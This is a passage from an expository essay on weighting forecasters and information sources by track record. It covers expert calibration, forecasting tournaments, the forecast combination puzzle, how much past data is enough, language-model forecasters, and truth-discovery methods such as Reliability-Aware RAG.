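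Cooke replied that holding back one question at a time is biased against weighting. Emil, the overconfident expert from the earlier example, shows why. His calibration score on all ten questions is 0.002. If the analyst holds back a question Emil got badly wrong, his score on the other nine rises to about 0.008. If the analyst holds back one he got right, it falls to about 0.0007. Emil therefore gets his highest weight on the questions where he does worst. This is a good objection, and the bias should be weaker in tests that hold back several questions at once. But all these tests score panels on calibration questions, so they assume that experts who do well on those also do well on the questions the client paid for.

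### Forecasting tournaments

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, with polls, where they state probabilities. It used two seasons of the Good Judgment Project, in which more than 2,400 volunteers forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the markets when the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records who updated often, and adjusted the final probabilities to improve calibration.

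This is good evidence for the combined method but weaker evidence for track-record weighting itself, because the main comparison changes several things at once. For example, favouring recent forecasts would help even if all forecasters were equally skilled, because old forecasts miss later news.

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues ask why combining forecasts helps. They use four years of data from the same tournaments and split a forecaster's shortcomings into bias, noise and missing information. Bias is a steady tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Noise is random scatter from reacting to things that are irrelevant to the event. Missing information consists of relevant facts the forecaster doesn't have.

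They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and a more elaborate statistical method also reduced bias and made better use of information spread across the crowd. If two people know the same facts but disagree because one made a mistake, averaging removes part of the error. But if they disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, as with the two doctors, averaging treats valuable knowledge as noise.

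Weighting by track record can give more influence to people who are less noisy or better informed, but it is still a form of averaging. This may be partly why successful systems often also push the weighted result away from 50%.

The tournaments also show that skill can last. At the end of each year, the project chose the top 2% as superforecasters and let them work together the next year. Satopää and colleagues compare them with four other groups, whose members worked alone or in teams, with or without training. The superforecasters were the most accurate by a substantial margin. Some of that margin may come from working with other excellent forecasters, since teamwork improved accuracy in the other groups too. But if the original rankings had been pure luck, most of the advantage should have disappeared.

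Selecting the forecasters with the best records can still give worse results than using everyone. Nikos Bosse (2023) compared small groups of forecasters with the best past scores against the whole community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the small groups usually did worse. The Metaculus community forecast is a median that favours recent forecasts, so it was harder to beat than a plain average. The superforecasters were also a much larger group, since 2% of several thousand people is still dozens. A very small group loses much of the error cancellation that makes a crowd useful, so its members have to be much better than everyone else to make up for it.

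### Economic surveys and the combination puzzle

Economists have known for decades that simple averages of forecasts tend to do at least as well as weighted averages that should be better in theory. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds more error than the weighting removes.

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, ran the same methods on two very different datasets. The first comes from a 2020 competition to predict Walmart's daily sales. Using the top-ranked teams' forecasts for 154 sales series, they learned weights from the first 21 days and tested them on the next seven. The second is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. There they tested current- and next-quarter forecasts from 2000 to mid-2025,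 using each forecaster's record over the preceding few years.

The table shows the change in typical error relative to a simple average. Positive numbers mean the method did better. "Contribution" means keeping only the forecasters who had improved the group's average and weighting them equally. "Common correlation" is covariance weighting that assumes the same error correlation for every pair of forecasters. The last column is Su and colleagues' new method, which the next part explains.

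| Forecasts | Inverse-variance | Contribution | Common correlation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, top 5 teams | +0.2% | −3.3% | −0.8% | +2.3% |
| Walmart, top 15 teams | +1.0% | +0.9% | +2.3% | +4.5% |
| Walmart, top 50 teams | +1.7% | +2.5% | +4.2% | +6.2% |
| US GDP growth | −0.3% | −1.1% | −0.5% | +4.1% |
| Change in US unemployment | +4.2% | −48.3% | −0.4% | +5.7% |
| US inflation | −3.7% | −5.0% | −2.2% | +2.5% |

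The three methods that rely only on past records mostly helped on Walmart sales but failed in eight of nine cases on the economic survey. Su and colleagues suggest this is because economists join and leave the survey, which makes past performance a less reliable guide. The Walmart teams stayed the same throughout, and the test came immediately after the period used to set the weights.

The −48.3% comes entirely from forecasts for the current quarter, where the contribution method's typical error was more than three times that of the simple average. The method did slightly better than the average for the next quarter. Squared errors over about 100 quarters can depend heavily on a few extreme ones, and US unemployment jumped to an extraordinary level in spring 2020, so the result is weak evidence that the contribution method is usually this bad. Still, a method that drops people completely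 has more room to fail.

The Walmart results also show the danger of following only one source. For each sales series, using only the team that had done best so far was 5% to 13% worse than the simple average, depending on how many teams were in the pool.

The European Central Bank runs a similar survey of professional forecasters. In *Combining Expert Forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried many ways of combining its forecasts, including performance-based weights, regression and shrinkage. Few methods beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

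Weighting by track record gains so little in this survey partly because the forecasters' errors are highly correlated, at about 0.995 by one estimate. At that level, by the formula for dependent sources, 50 equally accurate forecasters are worth barely more than one. They all see the same official data and are surprised by the same events, so moving weight from one to another changes the forecast very little.

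The evidence from pandemic forecasting is more mixed. Many research teams sent weekly COVID-19 forecasts to a US hub, which combined them. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Trained and Untrained Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the United States*, compared equal weights with weights learned from recent performance. Teams that did well in one period often did badly in another, and some forecasts occasionally had little to do with the reported data. In those conditions, the researchers recommend the equally weighted median because a few extreme forecasts barely affect it. They found that learned weights could help, though, where some teams had performed consistently well.

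### Combining past records with current disagreement

A track record can't show whether a usually good forecaster has made a typing error today. The median and similar methods protect against such errors, but they don't account for past accuracy. Regularized Ensemble Forecasting, the new method in the table, is meant to do both.

It starts with a weight $s_i$ for each source, based on past errors. It then looks at today's forecasts $\mu_i$ and how far each one is from their average $\bar\mu$. In its simplest form, it chooses the weights $w_i$ that minimise

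$$\sum_i w_i^2(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i (w_i-s_i)^2 ,$$

where the weights have to add up to 1 and none can be negative. The first sum gets bigger when a source far from the group has a lot of weight. The second gets bigger when the weights move away from those that the track record suggests. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose three analysts forecast that a company's sales will grow by 2%, 3% and 7%. The simple average is 4%. The third analyst has the best record, so the weights based on past errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

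| $\lambda$ | Weight on 2% | Weight on 3% | Weight on 7% | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today's forecasts only) | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 4.4% |
| Very large (track record only) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 5.2% |

With $\lambda$ at 10, the third analyst still has the most weight, but less than the record alone would give.

Su and colleagues use past data to choose $\lambda$. For Walmart, they calculated the track-record weights from 14 days of data and tried a range of values for $\lambda$ on the next day. They repeated this, moving forward one day at a time, until they had seven test days, and kept the value with the smallest average error. Their results come from averaging six versions of the method, which differ in how sharply they penalise unusual forecasts and departures from the track record.

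The new method beat the simple average in every row of the earlier table. It also beat the alternatives on everything except unemployment one quarter ahead, where an ordinary regression did best. That regression did terribly on most other tests, and with 20 Walmart teams its error was more than six times that of the simple average. The new method's improvements are a few percent, and the evidence that it beats the simple average for GDP growth is fairly weak (p = 0.08). Still, its success on the survey is encouraging, because weights based only on the past mostly failed there.

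My main doubt is about applying the method to the web. It gives less weight to sources that are further from the group, though its designers acknowledge that an unusual forecast may reflect valuable private information. Copying makes this problem worse. In the bridge example, the average of the three dates is 1932⅓, and the archive is twice as far from it as the other two sites. If the method used only current disagreement, it would give the archive one ninth of the weight, even if the directory had copied the blog. A strong enough pull towards the track record would prevent this, but someone would have to choose $\lambda$ using data with similar amounts of copying.

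### Language models as forecasters

Building a long track record and testing weights on it is easier with language models than with people, because the models can all answer the same thousands of questions, whereas people may drop out halfway through.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested learned weights on forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks about future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they checked whether two weaker models combined could match the most accurate one. With learned weights, at least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups.

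The researchers learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. But they picked the winning pairs by their scores on the test half, and with about 70 pairs in an average group, at least one will usually score well by luck. They also picked the best single model by its score on the test half, which made it harder to beat, but they chose it from far fewer candidates. The result of 11 out of 16 therefore shows that good pairs existed, but not how often someone could have found one in advance.

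The results for all 1,121 pairs are more useful here because they don't depend on picking a few successful pairs afterwards. They clearly favor learning weights from past data. With learned weights, 28% of pairs matched or beat the best model in their group, compared with 6% for the simple average. Learned weights also gave a better Brier score than equal weights for 949 of the pairs (85%).

However, part of the gain probably comes from correcting the models' tendency to give probabilities that are too high, not from one model being better than the other. An ordinary average can't make this correction, but the learned weights could because they didn't have to add up to 1. In one group, the best pair combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weighted 0.53, with GPT-4o, weighted 0.13. If both models give 60%, this combination gives 40%. Peng and colleagues single out five groups where pairs did especially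 well, and in all five the best pair's weights add up to less than 0.8.

They tested this explanation by recalibrating the weaker models one at a time, without combining them. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's best original model in 7 of 16 groups, but it matched the best pair in only 2. So combining models helped, but recalibration alone produced a good deal of the improvement. The best original model wasn't recalibrated, so we don't know how many pairs would have beaten it if it had been.

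The test may also overstate how well the weights work, because the questions were split at random rather than by date, and some had several parts that could land in different halves. New questions next year would probably be less similar to the old ones.

The simple average is harder to beat when the forecasts come from one model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news and makes ten separate forecasts for each question. On a set of ForecastBench questions, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the simple average of ten had 0.1140. The median and an average without the extremes had almost identical scores. There was no track record to use, because all ten forecasts came from the same system and any differences in their past accuracy would be luck.

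The researchers also asked a language model to combine the forecasts. It scored 0.1191 when it had to choose the best of the ten and 0.1168 when it could write its own after reading them, both worse than the simple average. According to Alur and colleagues, models tend to give too much weight to unusual opinions. A third version looked for disagreements, ran new searches to settle them and changed the average only when it was highly confident. It scored 0.1125. Pushing the simple average away from 50% by a fixed amount helped more, bringing its score to 0.1076.

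They did find unequal weights useful when combining their system with prediction-market prices. On 1,610 questions from active markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A combination that gave the system about one third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. The less accurate source still received substantial weight, much like the loner in the earlier example. On an easier set of market questions, where the system was the better forecaster, the learned combination gave it 87% of the weight and scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075 alone. The researchers don't report how an equal average would have done, so these results show the value of combining more than the value of unequal weights.

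Tao, Li and Fan (2026) had less success in *ForecastGym*. They gave four models from different companies the same search results for 144 prediction-market questions. Three of the models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.220, and the fourth had 0.244. The average of all four scored 0.219 and the median 0.215, about the same as the best single model. The market scored 0.176. Giving the market 80% of the weight and the models 20% produced 0.179, which was no better than the market alone.

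None of these combinations used weights learned from a track record, but such weights probably wouldn't have helped much. Three of the models were almost equally accurate, so the weights could have done little except reduce the influence of the fourth. All four models also read the same search results, so no weighting could have supplied facts missing from those results. When Tao and colleagues used a language model to diagnose the cases where the models were furthest behind the market, it attributed the gap to missing public information nearly three times as much as to misreading.

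### What separates wins from losses

How much the sources differ in skill seems to matter most. In the Walmart results, the researchers added teams in order of their ranking. With only the top 5 teams, the simple average was hard to beat. As they added weaker teams, the simple average got worse and the gain from weighting grew. So a simple average of carefully chosen sources already contains a lot of track-record information, since somebody used past results to choose them.

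When sources are equally good, a high correlation between their errors makes the choice of weights almost irrelevant, but when they differ in skill, it can make the choice more important, because averaging in a worse source no longer cancels much error. Suppose one source's typical error is 20% larger than another's. If their errors are independent, a simple average is almost as accurate as the best weighting, as we saw. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, using only the better source gives a typical error about 7% smaller than the simple average does. However, it is hard to tell which source is better, since highly correlated sources often have nearly identical records.

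Having many sources helps both methods. A simple average of a large group cancels a lot of noise, which makes it hard to beat, but a large group also has more bad sources for track-record weighting to mark down. In the Walmart data, Su and colleagues found that their method relied more on past performance as the pool grew. For language models, the benefit of adding more can run out quickly. In the study of weaker models, the number of successful groups rose from 11 with pairs to 12 with groups of three, then returned to 11 with groups of four or five.

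More sources also mean more weights to learn, which requires a longer track record. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 training questions to learn two weights. The regression that failed so badly on Walmart sales had 21 days of data to learn as many as 50 weights. Methods that stay close to equal weights need less data, which is probably why inverse-variance weights rarely did much harm in these comparisons.

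Finally, the old questions have to resemble the new ones. The same system from Alur and colleagues earned 87% of the weight against one set of market prices and about 33% against another. The search tool matters too. In ForecastGym, changing the search service that supplied one model's evidence moved its Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models. A track record would therefore have to cover the model together with the search tool it used, not just the model.

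Websites probably differ in accuracy much more than professional economists do, which is a good reason to expect weighting to help. But the favourable results above come mainly from settings without the web's problems of copying and missing records.

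## How much track record is enough?

Suppose two sources estimate the same kind of quantity, with independent errors that average out to zero, and one source's error variance is 20% larger than the other's. The ideal weight for the better source is 0.545, which would lower the expected squared error by 0.8% compared with a simple average. But an analyst has to estimate that weight, and an estimate based on 20 past outcomes will land between 0.43 and 0.66 about two thirds of the time. This spread is much larger than the gap between 0.545 and 0.5. On average, the estimated weights produce a squared error about 4% higher than equal weights do, even though the sources do differ in skill.

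### The break-even point

Call the two variances $a$ and $b$. A simple average has an expected squared error of $(a+b)/4$, and ideal weights bring it down to $ab/(a+b)$. The difference is the most that weighting can gain:

$$\frac{a+b}{4}-\frac{ab}{a+b}=\frac{(a-b)^2}{4(a+b)}.$$

Noise in the weights eats into this gain. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out how much. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, it adds an error equal to the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. That difference has a variance of $a+b$ here. The variance of the weight comes from a standard approximation. With normally distributed errors, an estimate of $a$ from $n$ outcomes has a variance of $2a^2/n$, and likewise for $b$. Carrying both uncertainties through the weight formula $b/(a+b)$ gives $4a^2b^2/\big(n(a+b)^4\big)$,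 so the cost of estimating the weights is about

$$\frac{4a^2b^2}{n(a+b)^3}.$$

The gain and the cost are equal when

$$n \approx \frac{16\,a^2b^2}{(a^2-b^2)^2}.$$

| Ratio of the variances | Ratio of the typical errors | Most that weighting can cut the typical error | Outcomes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 6% | 7 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.4% | 120 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.1% | 440 |

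The top row is the guidebook and the survey from the bridge example. The approximation is rough for such short records. An exact calculation gives 2 outcomes for that row instead of 1, though it also gives 7 for the next row. Real records usually have to be longer than the table shows, because extreme errors are more common in practice than under a normal distribution, and because an analyst who isn't sure that the sources are unbiased has to use part of the record to check. Claeskens and colleagues point out that if the weights and the forecasts are correlated, for example because they come from the same data, the combination can be biased even when every source is unbiased.

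The required record gets longer as the possible gain gets smaller, so missing the longest requirements loses little. Someone without the 440 outcomes in the bottom row gives up a 0.1% improvement.

Estimating weights adds more error as the number of sources grows. With two equally accurate, independent sources and $n$ past outcomes, noise in inverse-variance weights raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about $1/n$. With many such sources, the fraction is almost $2/n$. Estimating covariance weights adds far more error. For $m$ sources with normal errors, it multiplies the expected squared error of the ideal combination by $(n-1)/(n-m)$. With 35 past outcomes, that factor is 1.36 for ten sources and 2.4 for 21.

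### Estimation error and the combination puzzle

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this kind of error. They supported the explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of a study by Stock and Watson. They concluded that in one example from that study, the simple average's advantage was too small to matter in practice. So part of the puzzle may come from counting near-ties as losses for the weighted average.

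Smith and Wallis also support Bates and Granger's suggestion to ignore error correlations when estimating weights, which makes the estimates much less noisy. If two sources are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ideal weights are equal whether or not the correlation is included, but ignoring it cuts the error added by estimating the weights to a quarter.

Equal weights are usually wrong too, but their error doesn't depend on chance variation in the track record. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, notes that competing forecasts often have similar variances, and that the squared bias from imposing equal weights can then be smaller than the variance from estimating them. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* makes the same point in statistical learning terms, explaining that equal weights minimise estimation error but ignore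 the information in the training data.

The European Central Bank's survey, with its almost perfectly correlated errors, is an extreme case. In *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees*, Su (2021) kept the 21 experts who had answered regularly, which left 35 quarters of forecasts for estimating their weights. The experts' error variances were similar, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently. There was also no realistic way to estimate the weights, because a regression on these forecasts would be too unstable. Its condition number, which measures how far small changes in the data can move the result, was 31,112, and values of 30 to 100 already indicate moderate to strong overlap between the inputs.

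Estimation error is only part of the explanation. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) add two other possible causes: using weighting formulas that are invalid for the problem, and screening the candidates before combining them. Screening would fit the Walmart results for the top five teams.

*When to choose the simple average in forecast combination* (Blanc and Setzer, 2016) turns this reasoning into rules for choosing a method. The rules depend on the number of past outcomes and on how much the sources' error patterns change between the old data and the new, because a long record can still mislead if the sources have changed since. In the paper's empirical test, following these rules beat every other strategy considered, including always using a simple average.

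### Ranking sources takes longer

Finding out which of two sources is better can take surprisingly many checked answers. Suppose one source is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and someone checks $n$ answers from each, with independent results. The difference between their observed accuracies has a variance of $(0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4)/n = 0.45/n$. For the better source to come out ahead 95% of the time, the true gap of 0.1 has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so

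$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\times 0.45}{0.1^2} \approx 120.$$

With only ten checked answers each, the better source comes out ahead about 60% of the time and behind 24% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. Larger gaps in accuracy are much easier to detect. If the archive is right 90% of the time and the blog 60%, the archive will be ahead after ten answers each 92% of the time and behind less than 3%.

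Weighting sources by track record can improve on equal weighting before there is enough data to rank the sources confidently. For the two numerical sources whose variances differ by 20%, ranking them correctly with 95% confidence takes about 325 outcomes. Weighting by track record matches the accuracy of equal weighting at 120 outcomes, when the better source still has only about an 84% chance of having the better record. Similar records produce similar weights, so getting the order slightly wrong reduces accuracy very little. A rule that follows only the top source would rely entirely on the worse source if the order were wrong.

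### Short records in simulations and real data

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) simulates three forecasters who each have different information about a quantity. It compares equal weights with fixed weights estimated from either 16 or 125 past outcomes. The table's score extends the Brier score to forecasts of a number, so lower is better.

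| Lead of the best forecaster | Equal weights | Weights from 16 outcomes | Weights from 125 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| About 12% | 0.98–0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| About 30% | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

With 16 outcomes, estimated weights won only when the best forecaster was far ahead, and even then they did no better than following that forecaster alone. The break-even formula gives a similar result, although it assumes two sources with independent errors. If the leads are differences in typical error, the formula's break-even point is about 60 outcomes for a 12% lead and 7 for a 30% lead.

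In Krüger's real data, estimated weights had no clear or consistent benefit over equal weights. For US inflation, he combined a forecast based on a survey of economists with one from a statistical model, using the latest 16 quarters to estimate the weights. Estimated weights scored 1.10 and equal weights 1.19 for the current quarter, but the order reversed for forecasts a year ahead, at 1.76 and 1.70. Neither difference was statistically significant. He also combined ten forecasts of exchange rates using 125 days of data. Estimated weights were significantly better for the Canadian dollar but not for the euro, the yen or the pound, and equal weights tended to do better when he measured squared error instead.

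### How quickly human forecasters show their skill

In 2018 and 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. SAGE, one of the competing research groups, used it to study how soon a forecaster's record becomes useful and what can be used instead before then. The group analysed 326 volunteers who forecast 188 geopolitical questions in the first season. Before starting, the volunteers had taken about 50 minutes of tests on reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

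The tests, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Past performance became the more useful predictor after only 20 questions had been settled. After 80 questions, the best model, which combined past performance with the tests, explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters on the remaining questions.

Volunteers chose which questions to answer, and the average volunteer answered only 14 of the 188, so 20 settled questions meant just a few scored answers per person. At that stage, the most useful measure of a volunteer's performance was how many forecasts they had made. People who kept revising their forecasts tended to be better forecasters, and this showed up sooner than differences in accuracy. Estimated accuracy became the most useful measure only after about 40 questions.

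In the second season, 547 paid online workers forecast 398 questions. They had to make a minimum number of forecasts in each session, so activity varied less, and past accuracy was the best performance measure from the start. But learning was slower, and the best model explained 35% of the differences after 80 questions and 53% after 200.

Predicting who will do well is easier than improving the combined forecast. When the SAGE researchers used their skill estimates as weights, every version beat equal weighting in the first season, by 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations. Adding past accuracy to the test results improved the combined forecast by at most 0.02. Past accuracy helped more in the second season, but elaborate ways of measuring it did no better than simple ones. Most of the benefit came from some reasonable estimate of skill. Nobody can give a website a reasoning test, though, so test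 results can't replace a track record for websites.

Analysts turn to experts when other data can't supply the answer (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018), so expert panels can't wait for a track record to build up. They create one on the spot with calibration questions, also called seed questions. Panels in the TU Delft database have used 5 to 55 of them.

Ten questions are enough to expose someone as overconfident as Emil, but not to rank the good experts. The calibration score is roughly a p-value, so for perfectly calibrated experts it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts give equally informative ranges, one will get more than twice the other's weight half the time, by luck alone. Asking more questions makes badly calibrated experts easier to detect, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck on the weights of perfectly calibrated ones.

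SAGE tried a simple version of this approach by asking forecasters how confident they were in their answers to the political knowledge quiz. Overconfidence on the quiz did not consistently predict accuracy in the tournament. But the quiz was a weak measure, because people's answers to different questions were only weakly related. The result is therefore not much evidence against well-designed calibration questions.

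### Getting more from a short record

The simplest remedy is to move the estimated weights part of the way back to equal weights. For two sources, if $\hat w$ is the estimated weight of one, use

$$w = \tfrac12 + s\left(\hat w-\tfrac12\right), \qquad s \approx \frac{n}{n+n^*},$$

where $n^*$ is the break-even number of outcomes. In this approximation, $s$ is also the share of the possible gain that the combination captures. At the break-even point, fully estimated weights gain nothing, but going halfway captures half of what is available. With 30 outcomes and a break-even point of 120, the weights should move only a fifth of the way from equal to estimated. The catch is that $n^*$ depends on the true variances. An analyst has to guess them or choose $s$ by testing several values on held-back data.

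Su applies the same idea to regression. His method looks for weights that would have fitted past outcomes well but adds a penalty for moving away from equal weights:

$$\min_{\mathbf w}\ \sum_t\Big(y_t-\sum_i w_i f_{it}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\Big(w_i-\frac1m\Big)^2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the $m$ weights closer together. Su's full method also uses committees of different sizes and gives more influence to those that have recently done well. On the European survey, it did about as well as the simple average before COVID-19 and beat it during the recession that followed, although its errors jumped at the start of the pandemic. That is a reasonable result for unpromising data, but the advantage comes from a few very unusual quarters.

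Regularized Ensemble Forecasting, the method from Su and colleagues, needs only a summary of each source's track record, so it works even when the sources have answered different questions.

Shared questions still help because they remove much of the luck from the comparison. If two sources find the same questions easy or hard, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to rank them. Suppose the 70% source is right and the 60% source wrong on 15% of questions, and the reverse happens on 5%. Ranking them with 95% confidence then takes about 50 shared questions, compared with about 120 per source if each answers different questions.

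When sources answer different questions, adjusting for difficulty can recover some of this advantage. A site that gets 60% right on questions where other sources average 50% is probably better than one that gets 75% right where others average 80%. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, makes the adjustment more formal. In a common version, a source with skill $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

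$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(\theta-d)}},$$

where $d$ is the question's difficulty and $c$ is how sharply it separates strong sources from weak ones. A surprising success on a hard question then says more than another success on an easy one.

The SAGE researchers used a variant that also adjusted for timing, since forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches. It predicted later skill better than plain averages did. A simpler model that adjusted only for average difficulty and timing did about as well on new data and ran in seconds, while the full version could take an hour. But both models need sources to have answered enough of the same questions to tell a hard question from a weak source. If only one website has answered a question and got it wrong, the question may be hard or the website may be weak.

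### A website with five checked claims per topic

Suppose someone checks five of a website's claims in each of five topics, and the site got 2 of 5 right in medicine and 16 of 20 in the other four topics combined. Even if the site were right 80% of the time in every topic, there would be a 26% chance that it got two or fewer right in at least one of them. It would therefore be rash to take the medical record at face value as a reliability of 40%, which would make a log-odds vote count the site's medical claims as evidence that they are false.

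Pooling across topics uses the rest of the site's record to make the estimate more stable. If the other topics count as ten earlier answers, eight of them right, the estimated medical reliability becomes $(8+2)/(10+5)=67\%$, and a medical claim from the site doubles the odds in its favour. If they count as only two earlier answers at the same accuracy, the estimate is 51% and a claim barely changes the odds. The right amount of pooling depends on how much reliability varies between topics within a typical site, which could be estimated from the records of many other sites but not from five claims.

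A few checks can be enough when a source is much more reliable than the others. In the bridge question, we assumed that the archive is 90% reliable and the other two sites are 60% reliable. If the archive's reliability instead has to be estimated, starting from the Beta(6,4) prior, and five of its dates are checked, its answer of 1931 wins the vote if all five are right, but 1933 wins if one is wrong.

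| Checked dates from the archive | Correct dates needed for 1931 to win | Chance that the archive has that many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% |
| 20 | 15 | 99% |

Ten to twenty checked claims would therefore be enough for a question like this one, where the best source is much more accurate than the rest. But most of the web addresses in Google's Knowledge-Based Trust project yielded fewer than five facts, even with all topics counted together. For ordinary sites whose accuracy differs by ten percentage points or less, a separate record for each topic will usually be too short to show which is better, so nearly equal weights are safer.

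## Can reliability be estimated without checked answers?

For most websites, nobody has checked even five claims. But many sites make claims about the same things, and their agreements and disagreements are some evidence of how accurate each one is. If sources make their mistakes independently, accurate ones will often agree, because there is only one right answer and usually many wrong ones.

### Voting, scoring and voting again

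*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes errors in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. The method alternates between using the current error rates to estimate the true answers and using those answers to update the error rates. Computer scientists who apply this idea to websites call it truth discovery.

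Suppose the archive, the blog and the directory all give opening years for seven bridges. The archive and the blog agree on three of them, and the archive and the directory agree on another three. For the seventh, the blog and the directory give 1933 and the archive gives 1931. If each source gets one vote, 1933 wins. The archive then matches the winning answer on six of the seven bridges, and the other two sites each match it on four. A simple way to turn these shares into weights is to multiply each share by the number of sources and subtract 1.

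| Site | Matches with first vote | New weight | Matches with second vote | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 6 of 7 | 1.57 | 7 of 7 | 2.00 |
| Blog | 4 of 7 | 0.71 | 3 of 7 | 0.29 |
| Directory | 4 of 7 | 0.71 | 3 of 7 | 0.29 |

In the second vote, 1931 wins by 1.57 to 1.43. A third vote changes nothing, so the process stops. The archive's final estimated accuracy is 100%, which is too high because its own answers helped decide what counted as right.

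For yes-or-no claims, three sources are enough to work out the reliabilities directly. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of claims on which sources $i$ and $j$ agree. If errors are independent and equally common on true and false claims, then

$$(2r_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

If the archive has a reliability of 0.9 and the other two sites have 0.6 each, the archive agrees with each of them on 58% of claims, and they agree with each other on 52%. Putting only these percentages into the formula gives 0.9 for the archive, without any checked answers.

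However, the square root also has a negative solution, in which the archive is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Only the assumption that sources usually do better than chance rules this out. The formula also needs a lot of data, because its denominator is only 0.04 here, and even with 1,000 shared claims the denominator's typical sampling error is about 0.03.

Without checked answers, an algorithm can badly overestimate how accurate websites are. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, treats a claim as true if at least one of the sites making it is right, and ignores the sites that disagree. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) tested a version of it on the author lists that online bookstores gave for computer-science books. It put the stores' average accuracy at 91%. For the 46 stores with enough books to check, the real figure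 was 54%.

Reliability estimates are more dependable when they start from some known facts. Without any, the best version of Google's Knowledge-Based Trust had a Brier score of 0.090 on claims whose truth the researchers could determine. Only 11.5% of those claims were true, so giving each one an 11.5% chance would have scored about 0.102, almost as good. When Dong and colleagues set each source's starting accuracy from a reference database, the best score improved to 0.054. That improvement is large, though probably exaggerated because the test relied on the same database.

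### Reliability-Aware RAG

Hwang and colleagues' system, Reliability-Aware RAG, collects separate answers from sources and combines them by weighted vote, using truth discovery to set the weights. It first writes test questions from the sources' documents. A document blaming COVID-19 on 5G networks, for example, leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?" The system collects one answer per source, then runs the loop from the bridge example with the same weight formula. It scores sources only on questions they answered, so a small site doesn't lose points for gaps in its coverage.

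When a user asks a real question, a weighted vote among the four most reliable sources with a relevant answer decides the response. In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 dated the return of a television series to November 2018, while a third, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, gave the correct date of November 2017. With six sources in the pool, the weights came to 1.48 for 2018 and 4.34 for 2017.

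This formula is cruder than log-odds weights but better than raw accuracies. With the original bridge reliabilities, it gives the archive a weight of 1.7 and the other two sites 0.8 each, so 1931 wins by 1.7 to 1.6.

To test the system, the researchers built artificial sources from three question sets. In the hardest test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time and had documents on 60% of the questions. The system estimated the sources' reliability from 200 questions, and the researchers tested its answers on 1,400. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using a small Llama 3 model.

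| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal vote | Reliability-Aware RAG | Vote using true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With one unreliable source, all of the improvement over ordinary RAG came from asking each source separately and counting votes. The weights mattered when there were many unreliable sources, and the estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones.

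Cross-checking works here even though seven of the nine sources are usually wrong, because each false answer was drawn at random from a list of nine. On an average question, the right answer gets 1.5 votes and the wrong ones get 3.9 in total, but any particular wrong answer gets only about 0.4. If the unreliable sources had all given the same false answer, it would usually have won. The test therefore shows that the method can handle many unreliable sources only when their false answers differ.

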